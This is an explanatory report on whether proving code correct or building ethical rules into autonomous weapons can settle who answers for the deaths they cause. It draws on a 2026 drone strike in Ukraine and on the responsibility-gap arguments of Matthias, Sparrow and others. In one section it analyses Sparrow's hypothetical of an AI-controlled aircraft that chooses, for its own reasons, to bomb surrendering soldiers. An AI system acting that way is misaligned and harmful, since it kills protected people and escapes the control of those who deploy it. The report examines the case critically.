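# Whether flawless code or ethical programming can settle accountability for autonomous weapons

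## What is being claimed, and what do the words mean?

An autonomous weapon, once someone has activated it, identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. One objection to such weapons concerns accountability, meaning who must answer for the people they kill. Engineers might reply that they could prove the software free of errors or build ethical rules, such as the laws of war, into the machine. Some critics hold that neither would establish who must answer for the deaths.

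This claim is narrower than the case for a ban. Someone could accept it and still favour autonomous weapons, believing that accurate machines would kill fewer civilians than frightened soldiers do, or reject it and oppose the weapons for another reason, such as the danger that criminal groups will get hold of them. The claim draws on the idea of a responsibility gap, a harm for which it seems someone should bear responsibility, though nobody fairly can. The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term in 2004 for machines that learn, and Robert Sparrow raised the same worry about weapons in 2007.

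### What counts as an autonomous weapon

States discuss lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty. This report uses the definition in the *Rolling text* (2025), a draft dated 18 December 2025 from the treaty's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on LAWS. The draft covers any weapon, together with the technology built around it, that can identify, select and engage (attack) a target without intervention by a human operator. A system still counts if an operator sets the target's parameters beforehand, or if it only damages objects or injures people on a given occasion.

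The group agreed on a final version in September 2026. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, its chair told delegates that the definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its makers intended. He added that a weapon still meets the definition when people choose only a class of targets and the system picks the objects within it. He distinguished this from cases where the attackers have themselves identified a particular formation.

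The definition matters for responsibility because, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains, the person using the weapon may not know precisely which target it will strike, or when and where.

Simple autonomous weapons are old. *What are LAWS?*, an explainer from UNODA, the UN disarmament office, lists land mines, which act on a trigger once armed, and missile defence systems. Writers often classify weapons by the human's role, and *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry, gives the usual scheme: with a human "in the loop", the weapon does nothing until a person acts; with a human "on the loop", it acts while a person supervises and can step in; and with the human "out of the loop", it selects and engages targets alone after activation. In practice, these categories can overlap. A commander can switch off an automatic sentry gun, but the gun still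 picks its own targets, often too fast for the commander to stop it in time.

### How far armies use them in late 2026

The best-documented attack by a machine alone took place on 6 July 2026 in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* summarises a New York Times investigation of the attack. Operators launched about six small drones towards a petrol station, with no radio link back to them. The software on one drone chose what to hit, most likely propane tanks of a kind it had been trained to recognise. The drone missed, struck the wall of an apartment building and killed three civilians. Investigators found cameras in the wreckage but no antennas for reaching an operator. They also found unencrypted Nvidia minicomputers, and specialists could read the code that specified the drone's targets. The account comes largely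 from Ukrainian commanders and specialists, though recovered code is firmer evidence than most battlefield reports provide.

Commentators label the strike differently. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, took the description "fully autonomous" at face value. McAuliffe, in *Lethal algorithms*, called it "partial autonomy" because people chose the general area and software chose only the final strike point. She reserved the stronger label for Russia's V2U drone, which entered service in early 2025 and whose later versions, according to Ukrainian analysis, carried no hardware for outside communication. The difference in labels matters little, because under the December 2025 draft a weapon stays in the category even when humans limit its target. The Zaporizhzhia drone therefore belongs in it if the forensic account is right.

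Other claims are weaker. According to the Bulgarian report *Украински AI*, published in June 2026, a Ukrainian drone maker told New Scientist that ten autonomous quadcopters had killed two Russian soldiers near Bakhmut in a one-off test two years earlier. McAuliffe doubts that those drones selected their targets, since reports describe them as pre-programmed. In April 2026 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, still held that no system on the Ukrainian battlefield found, selected and engaged targets by itself, according to The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*. Its researchers had relied on interviews with Ukrainian soldiers and manufacturers, who know more about their own drones than about Russian ones, and the July strike happened after that assessment.

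Both armies routinely use a more limited system, in which a human operator still chooses the target and software steers the weapon over the last few hundred metres, so jamming no longer protects the target. The Decoder reports that this raises hit rates from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent.

Software that only recommends targets falls outside the definition because it does not attack. +972 Magazine and the Guardian described the Israeli systems Lavender and The Gospel as generating and ranking targets for a human to approve. The Israeli military disputes that description and calls Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence. Such systems still raise hard questions about how carefully anyone checks the list. Activists quoted in an Associated Press report that WFTV carried in November 2026 said autonomous weapons had been used in select instances but not rolled out widely.

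### The water truck

This report uses one invented case throughout. A commander sends a drone to patrol a road for two hours, with permission to strike military trucks. The drone destroys a civilian water truck, killing the driver.

The case is close to existing practice. *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*, from International Business Times Australia, describes how developers train targeting software on thousands of images to recognise categories such as "military truck". The commander chose the category and the drone chose the target within it, which is what the chair in Geneva said would count. The commander was not obviously careless either, since limits on time and area are among the precautions that the December 2025 draft recommends.

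The story so far leaves out why the drone fired, which may matter a good deal. Perhaps a programming slip made the software skip a check. Perhaps the classifier, which sorts camera images into categories, mistook a water tank for a fuel tank. Or perhaps the truck had carried soldiers that morning and gone back to carrying water by noon. The International Committee of the Red Cross describes a case of this last kind in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), in which a civilian bus carries troops and then returns to civilian use before the strike. It wants states to limit autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships, because these are much less likely to have become civilian by the time the weapon arrives.

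Who might have to answer for the driver's death?

- The programmer, who wrote the code or chose the training images.
- The manufacturer, which sold the drone and described what it could do.
- The tester, who passed it as fit for roads with civilian traffic.
- The commander, who chose the road, the hours and the class of target.
- The state, which bought the weapon and is fighting the war.
- The machine, which picked the truck.

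States have provisionally removed the machine from this list. Under the December 2025 draft, responsibility and accountability "cannot be transferred to machines". The draft does not settle how responsibility is divided between the people and the state, or whether any of them did something they could fairly be blamed for.

### Blame, reasons and payment

"Responsible" has several meanings, and a person can be responsible in one sense but not another. Blameworthiness means deserving blame or punishment for a wrong committed through intent, recklessness or negligence. If the commander knew that the drone confused water trucks with fuel trucks and sent it anyway, he was reckless and deserves blame. Answerability means having to give the reasons for a killing, whether or not it was wrongful. A commander who took every precaution may be blameless and still owe the driver's family an explanation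 of why an armed drone was watching that road. Liability is a legal duty to pay or to undergo punishment, and it can exist without moral blame. A state might have to compensate the family even if no official did anything wrong. Accountability, the word in dispute, is the practice of making someone explain a killing and face the consequences, in morals, law or politics.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that the responsibility gap is at least four problems with different causes. Much of the later debate uses this classification, and the distinctions above help in understanding it.

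The *culpability gap*, the one Matthias had in mind, opens when something goes wrong and everyone involved has a good excuse. Fair blame requires intention, foresight or control, and each person in a long chain of suppliers and users working with opaque software may lack all three. Large bureaucracies produced such gaps before learning machines existed. The *moral accountability gap* opens when people can no longer explain their actions to one another. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of a doctor who cannot tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis because a program produced it. Similarly, the commander could explain why he sent the drone but perhaps not why it identified that truck as military.

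The *public accountability gap* concerns officials, who owe an explanation to a forum, such as a parliament, that can question them, pass judgement and impose consequences. It widens when real discretion moves to programmers and private contractors whom the forum cannot easily examine. The *active responsibility gap* arises earlier, when people who design or use a system do not see their duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or will to act on it. The two philosophers give the example of soldiers who know that they must use a new AI weapon lawfully, but use it illegally because they have too little training or cannot resist pressure from superiors.

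Blameworthiness matches the culpability gap. Answerability covers both the moral and the public accountability gaps, which differ in who may demand reasons and what can follow. Liability has no gap of its own in this scheme. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci treat it mainly as the legal side of culpability, and they warn against "legal solutionism", the hope that new liability rules alone would close every gap. Active responsibility matches none of the three terms because it concerns duties before the harm, but it still affects blame. If a tester skipped the trials with civilian traffic, that earlier failure of duty would make blame fair afterwards.

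Closing one gap may therefore leave another open. A drone that logged a clear reason for every strike would help the commander explain the strike on the water truck. But the log might also show that nobody had been negligent, in which case the family would have no one to blame even though they knew why the strike happened.

### What engineers can promise

A specification is the written statement of what the software must and must not do. The drone's specification might permit a strike only inside the road corridor, within the two hours, and on a vehicle the classifier labels a military truck with a confidence score of at least 0.95. Verification means showing, by mathematical proof or testing, that the software meets this specification. Validation means showing that the specification and the finished system suit the real task. The CCW draft comes close to validation when it recommends testing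 with realistic simulations of use in operational environments.

Suppose the classifier gives the water truck a score of 0.97 and the drone fires. Verification would find no fault, because the drone obeyed every line of its specification. Validation might have found one, if someone had tested the classifier on water trucks or had noticed that a high score does not guarantee that the software has correctly identified what is on the road.

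Machine ethics is the project of building moral or legal rules, or moral reasoning, into a machine's decisions. The best-known proposal for weapons is the roboticist Ronald Arkin's ethical governor, a software module that would block attacks that violate coded laws of war or rules of engagement. Once programmers have written such a rule precisely enough to code, it becomes part of the specification, and they can verify that the machine follows it. Someone still has to judge whether it was the right rule for the situation.

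### Three meanings of "flawless"

People who speak of a flawless weapon may mean that it is *correct*, that it is *reliable enough*, or that it is *infallible*.

A weapon is correct if its code meets its specification. The drone that scored the water truck at 0.97 was correct.

An autonomous weapon is reliable enough if it errs no more often than morality or law allows. The philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller call this limit a tolerance level and want it set as low as technology allows. Nobody has agreed on a figure for autonomous weapons. The ICRC paper calls only for their targeting functions to be "adequately predictable and reliable". If the limit were one wrongful strike in a thousand, a fleet that struck 5,000 times at exactly that rate would make about five wrongful strikes and still count as reliable enough.

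A weapon is infallible if it never kills wrongly. Killing wrongly here means killing someone the attacker had no right to kill, whether or not anybody was at fault. Under the legal standard, even an infallible weapon might kill civilians, because humanitarian law forbids incidental harm to them only when it is excessive.

Correct code does not make a weapon reliable enough, since the specification may be poor, and a reliable weapon may contain bugs that never matter in use. Neither property makes a weapon infallible, so a drone with both can still burn the water truck by mistake, which leaves the question of blame open. An infallible drone would never wrongly strike the truck, so there would be no wrongful killing to blame anyone for. But it would still kill the drivers of real military trucks, and someone would still have to give the reasons for their deaths.

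## Why might nobody be responsible when a machine chooses the target?

Matthias and Sparrow both argue that nobody is responsible. Matthias's argument is about machines whose behaviour nobody can predict, and Sparrow's is about machines that make their own choices. In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2016) call Sparrow's the most important argument against autonomous weapons, although they reject it.

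### Matthias: no control without prediction

Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), starts from how people assign responsibility for ordinary machines. The operator is responsible for what a machine does as long as it works as its maker specified, and the maker is responsible when it doesn't. In one of his examples, someone who burns down his house with an ordinary candle has only himself to blame, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is to blame. The operator knows from a device's instructions, even unwritten ones, what it will do, and that knowledge gives him control over it.

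Machines that learn upset this arrangement. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. A person is fairly responsible for an outcome only if she had control over it, meaning that she knew the relevant facts and could freely choose between alternatives.
2. Nobody has that control over a machine without being able to predict what it will do.
3. If a machine goes on learning while it is in use, neither its maker nor its operator can predict what it will do.
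4. Therefore neither of them is fairly responsible for what it does.

Matthias illustrates this with the lifts in an office building, whose software learns from the traffic. A lift leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a business meeting at considerable cost. The manufacturer may even have a mathematical proof that the software will eventually find the shortest overall waiting times. But the software learns by trial and error, so it has to make mistakes on the way, and nobody can predict from the proof which passenger will suffer from them.

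The programmer loses control gradually. She can read a conventional program line by line and correct it. A neural network, the kind of software behind most image classifiers, stores what it has learned as a large set of numbers that nobody can interpret directly, so she can only test it on examples. If the network keeps learning in use, those tests go out of date. And when the machine works far away from her, as a missile's targeting system does, she may not hear of a mistake until much later.

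How far this applies to the water truck depends on whether the drone kept learning after delivery. If its makers had finished training the classifier by then, the same picture would always get the same score, and a tester who tried enough water trucks might have found the confusion. Some uncertainty would remain because nobody can test every picture, but much less than if the drone had kept learning as it flew.

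The second premise is more doubtful. A commander who cannot predict which strike will go wrong may still know roughly how many will. Matthias dismisses this in a footnote, arguing that even if 97 percent of lifts ran within 1 percent of their best performance, that would not guarantee against errors and so would not help answer the question of responsibility. But people regularly blame someone for taking a known risk, even though he could not tell how it would turn out. A drunk driver cannot predict whom he will hit, but this does not excuse him. If the commander knew that one strike in fifty hit a civilian vehicle and sent the drone down a busy road anyway, he controlled whether the people on that road faced the risk.

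The remaining case is harm that comes from a risk worth taking, and Matthias also gives an example of this. A technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with a radio delay of twenty minutes, and it falls into a hole. Matthias says that nobody is responsible and that society absorbs the loss as it does with other accidents. That is easy to accept when the loss is a vehicle, but Sparrow argues that it is not acceptable for nobody to be responsible when people are killed in war.

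### Sparrow: the machine that bombs surrendering soldiers

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an aircraft controlled by a sophisticated artificial intelligence that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and made clear that they want to surrender. Sparrow stipulates that there was no malfunction, targeting error or confusion about orders, and that the machine knew the situation and the likely consequences. It also had reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too much of a burden or that the bombing would frighten other enemy soldiers. None of its reasons justifies the killing, and a human who did the same would face a war crimes charge.

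Because of this stipulation, ordinary debugging would not have helped. A better classifier might have saved the driver of the water truck, but this machine had already recognised that the soldiers were surrendering. A coded rule against attacking people who surrender might not have saved them either, because Sparrow has in mind a machine that such a rule would not fully bind. It forms and revises its own beliefs and values as it learns, and its orders influence its actions but do not determine them.

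Sparrow offers a less exotic version in a footnote. The machine's "reasons" might just be the outcome of a calculation that weighs battlefield factors, which an observer would naturally describe as reasons. A weapon programmed to preserve friendly forces and attack enemy morale might arrive at the bombing this way. This version is easier to believe, but it makes Sparrow's conclusion harder to reach, because somebody chose those factors and gave surrender too little weight.

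From the case he builds an argument by elimination:

1. It is wrong to use a weapon if, by its nature, it is typically impossible to hold anyone fairly responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. The candidates are the people who designed or programmed the weapon, the officer who ordered its use, and the machine itself.
3. Once a weapon is autonomous enough, none of them is fairly responsible for what it chooses to do.
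4. Therefore it is wrong to use such a weapon.

### Must someone be responsible for each death?

Sparrow's main reason for the first premise is respect for the enemy. If nobody accepts responsibility for the decision to kill him, he writes, we treat him "like vermin", and his relatives never learn who was responsible and why. Sparrow adds that the rules of just conduct in war apply to persons, and that the duty to distinguish soldiers from civilians presupposes that someone is responsible for an attack that ignores it. He also expects disastrous effects on how armies fight if courts have nobody to prosecute for war crimes.

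Sparrow accepts that accidents happen in war and that sometimes nobody can fairly be blamed for them. A weapon fails his test only if this is its typical result. He thinks that anti-personnel mines and weapons of mass destruction fail in a similar way, since nobody who uses them decides which people will die. Yet he concedes in a note that people readily hold the user of a weapon of mass destruction responsible for all the deaths, because the user should have known that civilians were likely to be among them. By the same reasoning, a commander who knows that his drone will sometimes hit the wrong truck might be responsible when it does. Sparrow answers that the user of an autonomous weapon may lack this foresight, and that the machine is now another candidate for responsibility.

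Of Sparrow's reasons for wanting someone to be responsible, only the worry about prosecutions requires a person who is blameworthy. Relatives who ask why someone died want a person who is answerable, and a commander who had done nothing wrong could meet at least part of that demand by explaining why he sent the machine. But Sparrow rules out the three candidates by asking whether it would be fair to blame or punish them. Even if he is right about all three, it does not follow that nobody can answer for the deaths.

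Sparrow's appeal to respect draws on the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who held that whatever we intentionally do to another person must be aimed at him as a subject. Simpson and Müller reply that convention partly decides what counts as disrespect. Hardly anyone now thinks that artillery insults the people it kills at a distance, and people may get used to autonomous weapons in the same way. Sparrow accepted part of this in *Robots and respect* (2016). He wrote that the strongest form of his objection depends on seeing the robot itself as the killer. If the robot is only the means by which a commander kills, what respect requires is essentially a matter of convention, though he thought that this could still support a ban. *Robots and Respect* (2016), a response in the same journal, denies that autonomous weapons differ from accepted ones in the respect they show. Sparrow's concession also affects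 his 2007 argument, because if the robot is only a means, the commander is the killer and the obvious person to ask for reasons.

### The programmer and the commander

Sparrow thinks it is fair to hold programmers responsible only if they were negligent, and they may not have been. If the manufacturer warned buyers that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, whoever sends it into battle anyway takes over the responsibility. More importantly, a machine that learns from experience can make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow compares blaming programmers for those choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving their care.

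The manufacturer's warning suggests that the commander is responsible, and Sparrow notes that armies prefer this answer. An officer who orders long-range artillery fire accepts that some shells will land off target, and he remains responsible for the decision to fire. The same would hold for autonomous weapons if they were merely unpredictable. But their makers advertise them as more discriminating than shells. Sparrow thinks they differ from shells because they choose their own targets, and if the machine really did choose, blaming the officer would mean blaming him for a decision he did not control.

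Sparrow never says how autonomous a machine must be before nobody is responsible for what it does. He says that responsibility fades as autonomy grows and is gone "at some point". In footnotes, he admits that the sense in which such a machine "could" attack the wrong target remains somewhat mysterious, and that it is an oversimplification to say nobody else is responsible for an autonomous agent's actions, since others may share responsibility for creating the circumstances or for helping. This exception is large in war, because an officer armed the machine and sent it to a place where soldiers might surrender, and he could have left it on the ground. Human soldiers are fully autonomous, but their free choices do not excuse an officer who sends out men he knows to be murderous.

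Sparrow accepted in 2007 that requiring a person to approve every strike would keep someone responsible in the short to medium term. He predicted that armies would drop the requirement because combat would become too fast for human decisions and enemies would attack the communications links. The drone that hit Zaporizhzhia, which had no antenna for reaching an operator, fits this prediction. Approval might not be enough even if armies kept it. A pilot who fires a missile himself may be relying on software that has labelled another aircraft as hostile, and Sparrow asks whether the pilot is still responsible if the label is wrong.

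### Could the machine itself be responsible?

Sparrow argues that holding someone responsible means regarding them as a proper target of blame or praise, and therefore of punishment or reward. Punishing them has to make sense, even if it is no longer possible, as when a murderer has died. Sparrow thinks that punishment makes sense only for something that can suffer. People might satisfy their wish for revenge by docking a machine's wages, locking it up, sending electric shocks through its damage sensors or destroying it, but none of this would be punishment unless the machine suffered. Its suffering would have to move people as human suffering does, which a lack of oil in its gears would not. If the machine later proved innocent, people would have to feel that they had seriously wronged it and owed it compensation.

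Sparrow believes that no machine will ever meet this standard. If one did, he says, it would defeat the purpose of building it. Armies want robots to fight without risking their soldiers' lives, but a machine whose suffering mattered would itself be a soldier, and its commanders should care about its death as they would a human soldier's. This is a reason not to treat such a machine as expendable, but it doesn't show a gap in responsibility, because the machine could take the blame. An army might also still want it for its speed or accuracy.

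Punishment may not always require suffering. Sparrow says in a note that retribution and deterrence seem to require it, but that punishment meant to educate or reform an offender may not. Hellström, in *On the Moral Responsibility of Military Robots* (2012), points out that people already sue companies, punish them and accuse them of immoral behaviour, though a company is not a living thing. He adds that this can also be seen as the collective responsibility of the owners and employees, who do feel the effects of a fine. For a drone, the only comparable people are those who made it or sent it, and if they feel the effects of its punishment, they are the ones being punished.

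Hellström treats responsibility as something people assign to others. He expects them to assign more of it to robots as robots gain what he calls autonomous power, the amount and level of actions, interactions and decisions that an agent can manage on its own. A landmine acts alone but has little autonomous power because all it can do is explode. He suggests that it may make sense to "punish" a robot (the quotation marks are his) if it changes its behaviour in response to praise and blame, but he warns that an inclination to blame robots does not show that the blame is justified. He also shares the worry that people might blame robots to escape responsibility themselves. His account is therefore better at predicting how people will treat robots than at showing what robots deserve.

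In The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, the philosopher Zac Cogley argues that autonomous robots could deserve blame. A robot that must tell soldiers from civilians will sometimes get it wrong, he says, so its designers should give it a way to learn from criticism, which he calls "machine guilt". The robot would register that it had done wrong and how serious the wrong was, and would revise how it judges its possible actions. It would feel no pain, and its moral abilities would cover only its military work. Cogley thinks such a robot would deserve blame because blaming it would serve the usual purpose of marking the act as wrong and getting the wrongdoer to acknowledge it.

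He accepts that treatment that does no harm may not strictly count as punishment. But people could still express condemnation by disabling or destroying the robot, and this could teach, deter and restore trust as much as punishing humans does. If the only thing missing is the enjoyment of making a wrongdoer suffer, he thinks people should question that enjoyment. His robot would also avoid Sparrow's difficulty about soldiers, because it could deserve blame without having the moral standing of a human being.

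It is less clear that this would give the water truck driver's family what they lack. If engineers added pictures of water trucks to the training data after the strike, and the drone stopped making the mistake, few people would say that the drone had answered for the death. Cogley's robot would do more, since it could also tell people that it had done wrong and was changing. Whether that is enough depends on whether anything can acknowledge a wrong without caring about it. Cogley describes human guilt as caring about having done wrong, and says that machine guilt need not involve conscious experience. He also allows that designers could make the robot correct itself as soon as someone told it about the mistake, which would leave no need to punish it.

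### Child soldiers and the people who arm them

On Sparrow's view, a machine could be autonomous enough to relieve its commander of responsibility but not autonomous enough to bear any itself. To show that this is possible, he compares such machines to child soldiers. A child soldier makes real decisions, so the adults who send him do not fully control him, yet he understands too little about the morality of killing to be punished fairly. This problem remains even if the child is reliable. A child assassin might be more likely than a bomb dropped from a great height to kill a particular enemy, but the child could always do something else. When child armies kill civilians, Sparrow says, nobody is responsible for the deaths. He considers this one of the wrongs of using child soldiers, though not the main one.

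Simpson and Müller accept that such gaps can exist. In 1993 two ten-year-old boys abducted and killed a British toddler, James Bulger. The two philosophers say that if the boys' parents could not reasonably have foreseen the killing, nobody is fully responsible for it. With child soldiers, however, an adult has handed over the weapon. The Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children in northern Uganda and neighbouring countries. Simpson and Müller have no doubt that the group's leader, Joseph Kony, and the lieutenants who helped him and were old enough to know better are responsible for the killings those children carried out.

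Kony wanted unjust killings, which might make this too easy a case, so Simpson and Müller add one with an innocent purpose. Letting a learner driver take a car out alone is negligent, and whoever does so is responsible for what follows, however close she was to being able to drive. They conclude that a robot's near-autonomy likewise does not excuse the people who deploy it, who will usually include senior officers and politicians. Cogley objects that Simpson and Müller discuss only weapons too simple to raise Sparrow's problem. That is true of their later examples, but their reply about children concerns nearly autonomous machines.

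Hellström also suggests that commanders might share responsibility with robots, as parents do with small children. An officer who makes a subordinate responsible for a task remains responsible for it too.

Simpson and Müller's reply defeats the analogy as Sparrow uses it, since an adult who arms a child is plainly responsible. But the reply relies on negligence, so it does not cover every possible machine. Lending a car to a learner is negligent because she is not yet competent. Once she has passed her test, lending it to her is no longer negligent, but by then she can take the blame for her own driving. People usually develop competence at a task and the capacity to take the blame for it together, but a machine might have only the competence. If a drone had passed every test and made fewer mistakes than trained soldiers, sending it might not be negligent, and the drone still could not take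 the blame. Simpson and Müller recognise a gap of this sort, but attribute it to the degree of reliability that morality requires of a weapon, not to the weapon's autonomy.

### Which premises carry the argument

Sparrow's strongest argument is that the machine cannot be responsible, at least for weapons now in use, since even Cogley describes punishable robots as a long way off. His demand that someone be responsible is convincing if it means that someone must be answerable for each killing, but less so if it means that someone must always deserve punishment, which he does not require after an accident. His list of candidates also leaves out the state, and Hellström suggests that a whole society might share responsibility for its war robots, as it already accepts the deaths that follow from its choices about speed limits and road building. That could settle who pays compensation, but it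 would not give a grieving family a person to blame.

The argument depends most on the claim that a machine's choice cancels the responsibility of the people who sent it, which is also the claim Sparrow supports least. The claim holds only if the machine's decisions are its own in a strong sense. Sparrow wrote in 2007 that existing weapons were still comparable to other long-range weapons that may go astray, and in *Robots and respect* he placed the problem of responsibility at the upper end of a range that runs from landmines to machines with human abilities. Nothing in the investigators' account of the Zaporizhzhia drone suggests that it had purposes of its own that could conflict with its orders.

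Matthias's argument applies to more of today's weapons because it requires only that nobody can predict what they will do. But unpredictability alone does not excuse a commander who knew the risk. If the drone misidentified the water truck as a military one, the commander would be answerable for sending the drone, according to Sparrow's comparison with artillery. Whether he also deserved blame would depend on what he knew about the drone's mistakes and whether patrolling that road was worth the risk to people using it.

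## What does a proof that the code is correct establish?

Engineers can rule out some kinds of behaviour in advance, even though Matthias's argument depends on the claim that nobody can predict what a learning machine will do. They can do this with formal verification, a mathematical proof that covers every possible run of a program, including runs that no tester thought to try. Whether this helps settle who must answer for the water truck driver's death depends on what the engineers proved and what they assumed.

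### Proving one rule

Suppose the drone must never fire unless the classifier has labelled the target a military truck. Engineers could prove in four steps that it obeys this rule.

1. *Write the specification.* The engineers put the rule into a formal language: at every moment of every run, if the software sends the firing signal, the label stored for the current target is "military truck". A specification describes the right behaviour without saying how to produce it. The computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith, in *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), gives the example of a milk round. The specification asks for one delivery at each shop by the shortest total route, while the program lists the turns.
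2. *Model the program and its surroundings.* The engineers describe mathematically everything the software can store and every event that can change it, such as a new camera image, a switch to another target or a loss of power. The classifier appears in this model only as a source of labels, and it may supply any label at any time.
3. *Prove that no run breaks the specification.* The engineers show that the rule holds when the drone starts up, and that if it holds at one moment, no possible next step can break it. It therefore always holds. Suppose the software labels one truck, turns to another and keeps the old label. It could then fire at a vehicle that it had never classified. The proof would fail at the step where the target changes, and the engineers would have to make the software erase the label there.
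4. *List the assumptions.* The result holds only if the processor runs the program as the model describes, the camera shows the vehicle that the weapon will hit, the weapon fires only on the software's signal, and the tool that checked the proof works.

In model checking, a computer automates much of this by searching the model for any run that breaks the rule. Researchers have applied it to the ethical choices of an autonomous aircraft, as Nallur reports in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020).

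The proof assumes nothing about the classifier, so it guarantees that the drone will obey the rule whatever labels the classifier supplies. It does not establish whether those labels are right. If the classifier labelled every vehicle on the road a military truck, the drone could destroy them all without breaking the rule. A drone that never fired would also satisfy the rule, because the rule only forbids one kind of action.

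### The same proof on different roads

Suppose the classifier recognises 95 percent of military trucks and mistakes 0.1 percent of civilian trucks for military ones. The drone classifies each passing truck once and strikes every truck that it labels military. If M military trucks and C civilian trucks use the road, the drone will on average strike 0.95M military trucks and 0.001C civilian ones. The civilian share of the trucks it strikes is then

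0.001C / (0.95M + 0.001C).

| Road | Military trucks | Civilian trucks | Military trucks struck | Civilian trucks struck | Civilian share of strikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply road | 100 | 900 | 95 | 0.9 | about 1% |
| Busy highway | 100 | 9,900 | 95 | 9.9 | about 9% |
| Road after the army has left | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 1 | 100% |

The code, the proof and the classifier's error rates are the same on all three roads, but the civilian share of strikes rises because there are more civilian trucks for each military one. On the last road every strike is a mistake, even though the classifier correctly identifies 99.9 percent of civilian trucks.

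If a commander moved the patrol from the supply road to the highway, the civilian share would become about ten times as large with no change to the software. The programmer could not have known how much traffic the highway carried, but the commander or his intelligence staff could have estimated it. In this case, the most important fact about the risk to civilians is not in the code, and the people who could estimate it may never have seen the proof.

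The figure of 0.1 percent has to come from extensive testing. A classifier with exactly that error rate would classify 3,000 randomly chosen civilian trucks without a mistake only about 5 percent of the time. So if a tester tried 3,000 and found no mistakes, she could be 95 percent confident that the true error rate was below 0.1 percent. But this would apply only to roads where the trucks look like those in her sample. If the sample contained few water trucks, her result would be a poor guide to a road where trucks carry water to villages without piped water.

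### When the specification leaves out the moon

On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The moon had risen and was reflecting the station's radar signals, a possibility its designers had not foreseen. The people who met to assess the threat doubted the report, partly because the system was new and the Soviet leader, Khrushchev, was in New York.

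Smith argues that a proof of correctness would probably not have prevented the false alarm. Designers write both the program and the specification in terms of a simplified model of the world. If the model leaves out the moon, the program and the specification will too, and a proof that they agree will still succeed. He therefore wanted computer scientists to call this agreement "relative consistency" instead of "correctness".

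Even within the model, the specification may not express what its writer meant. Smith imagines a programmer who wants to split a number C into two factors and specifies that the program must produce A and B such that A × B = C. She proves that her program does this, then tries it on 14, expecting 2 and 7. It returns 1 and 14. If she changes the specification to exclude 1, the program could still meet it by returning −1 and −14.

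Smith also asks whose intention a correct program should fulfil. A wish for peace can pass through a president, a defence department, weapons designers and a computer company before it reaches a technician as an instruction about voltages. The drone's rule could change in the same way. A government wants to win the war lawfully, and its army wants to cut the enemy's supplies. The manufacturer receives an order for a drone that attacks military trucks. Once its engineers have trained the classifier, "military truck" means whatever resembles the pictures labelled as military trucks. Even if each person did what the previous one asked, the drone may attack vehicles that nobody in the chain wanted to attack.

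Smith points out that a court martial can punish a soldier who murders women and children even if he was following orders, because people know that instructions are incomplete and expect a soldier to notice when they no longer fit the situation. A proof that a drone's code is correct establishes that the drone will follow its instructions exactly, even in those situations.

Smith says that there is no theory of how a model relates to the world, and that simulations do not help because they rest on models too. This goes a little too far, because statistics offers a partial theory, which is how the tester could draw a conclusion from 3,000 trucks. But she needed real trucks that resembled the traffic on the road. Smith himself accepts this kind of evidence, since he says that people usually trust programs because they have worked well in use, and that a proof is at best additional insurance.

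### Where verified software has failed

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three verified systems that spread work or data over several computers, and found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network, the disk and the users, and nine of those made servers crash or hang. Three were in the verification tools and two in the specifications.

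One specification did not require the system to carry out each request only once. The system had code to discard duplicate requests, but when the researchers disabled it by changing seven lines, the altered program still passed verification. The developers replied that they had known about the omission and had not understood the property they were proving to include this requirement. A similar omission in a weapon's specification might allow the weapon to fire twice on one order, and the manufacturer could truthfully say that the proof had never covered this.

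Fonseca and colleagues searched for more than eight months and found no bugs in the verified protocols themselves, the part that is hardest to get right. They studied only three research prototypes, but a 2026 test had a similar result. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break a file-compression library that AI agents had written and proved correct. More than 105 million runs on unusual inputs exposed no memory faults in the verified code. The testing did expose one in the software that runs every program written in the same language, and a separate flaw in a part of the library that nobody had verified.

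Verification therefore removes errors from the code it covers. The drone's firing rule would suit verification because it is short and precise. The classifier and the parts that link the rule to the camera and the weapon would need separate checks.

### Can anyone verify the classifier?

Researchers are trying to extend proofs to neural networks, and they compare their tools in an annual competition. Eleven teams entered in 2026, up from eight in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, the organisers, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), still call neural-network verification an open problem.

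A typical task is to determine whether any small change to an image's pixels could change the label the network gives it. Suppose the image shows a water truck and each pixel may become slightly lighter or darker. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, starts with the range of values the pixels may take and calculates limits on the values each layer of the network can produce. If the lowest possible score for "water truck" is above the highest possible score for "military truck", no permitted change can make the network choose "military truck" over "water truck". If the ranges overlap, the tool splits the problem into smaller cases and tries again until it finds an answer or runs out of time.

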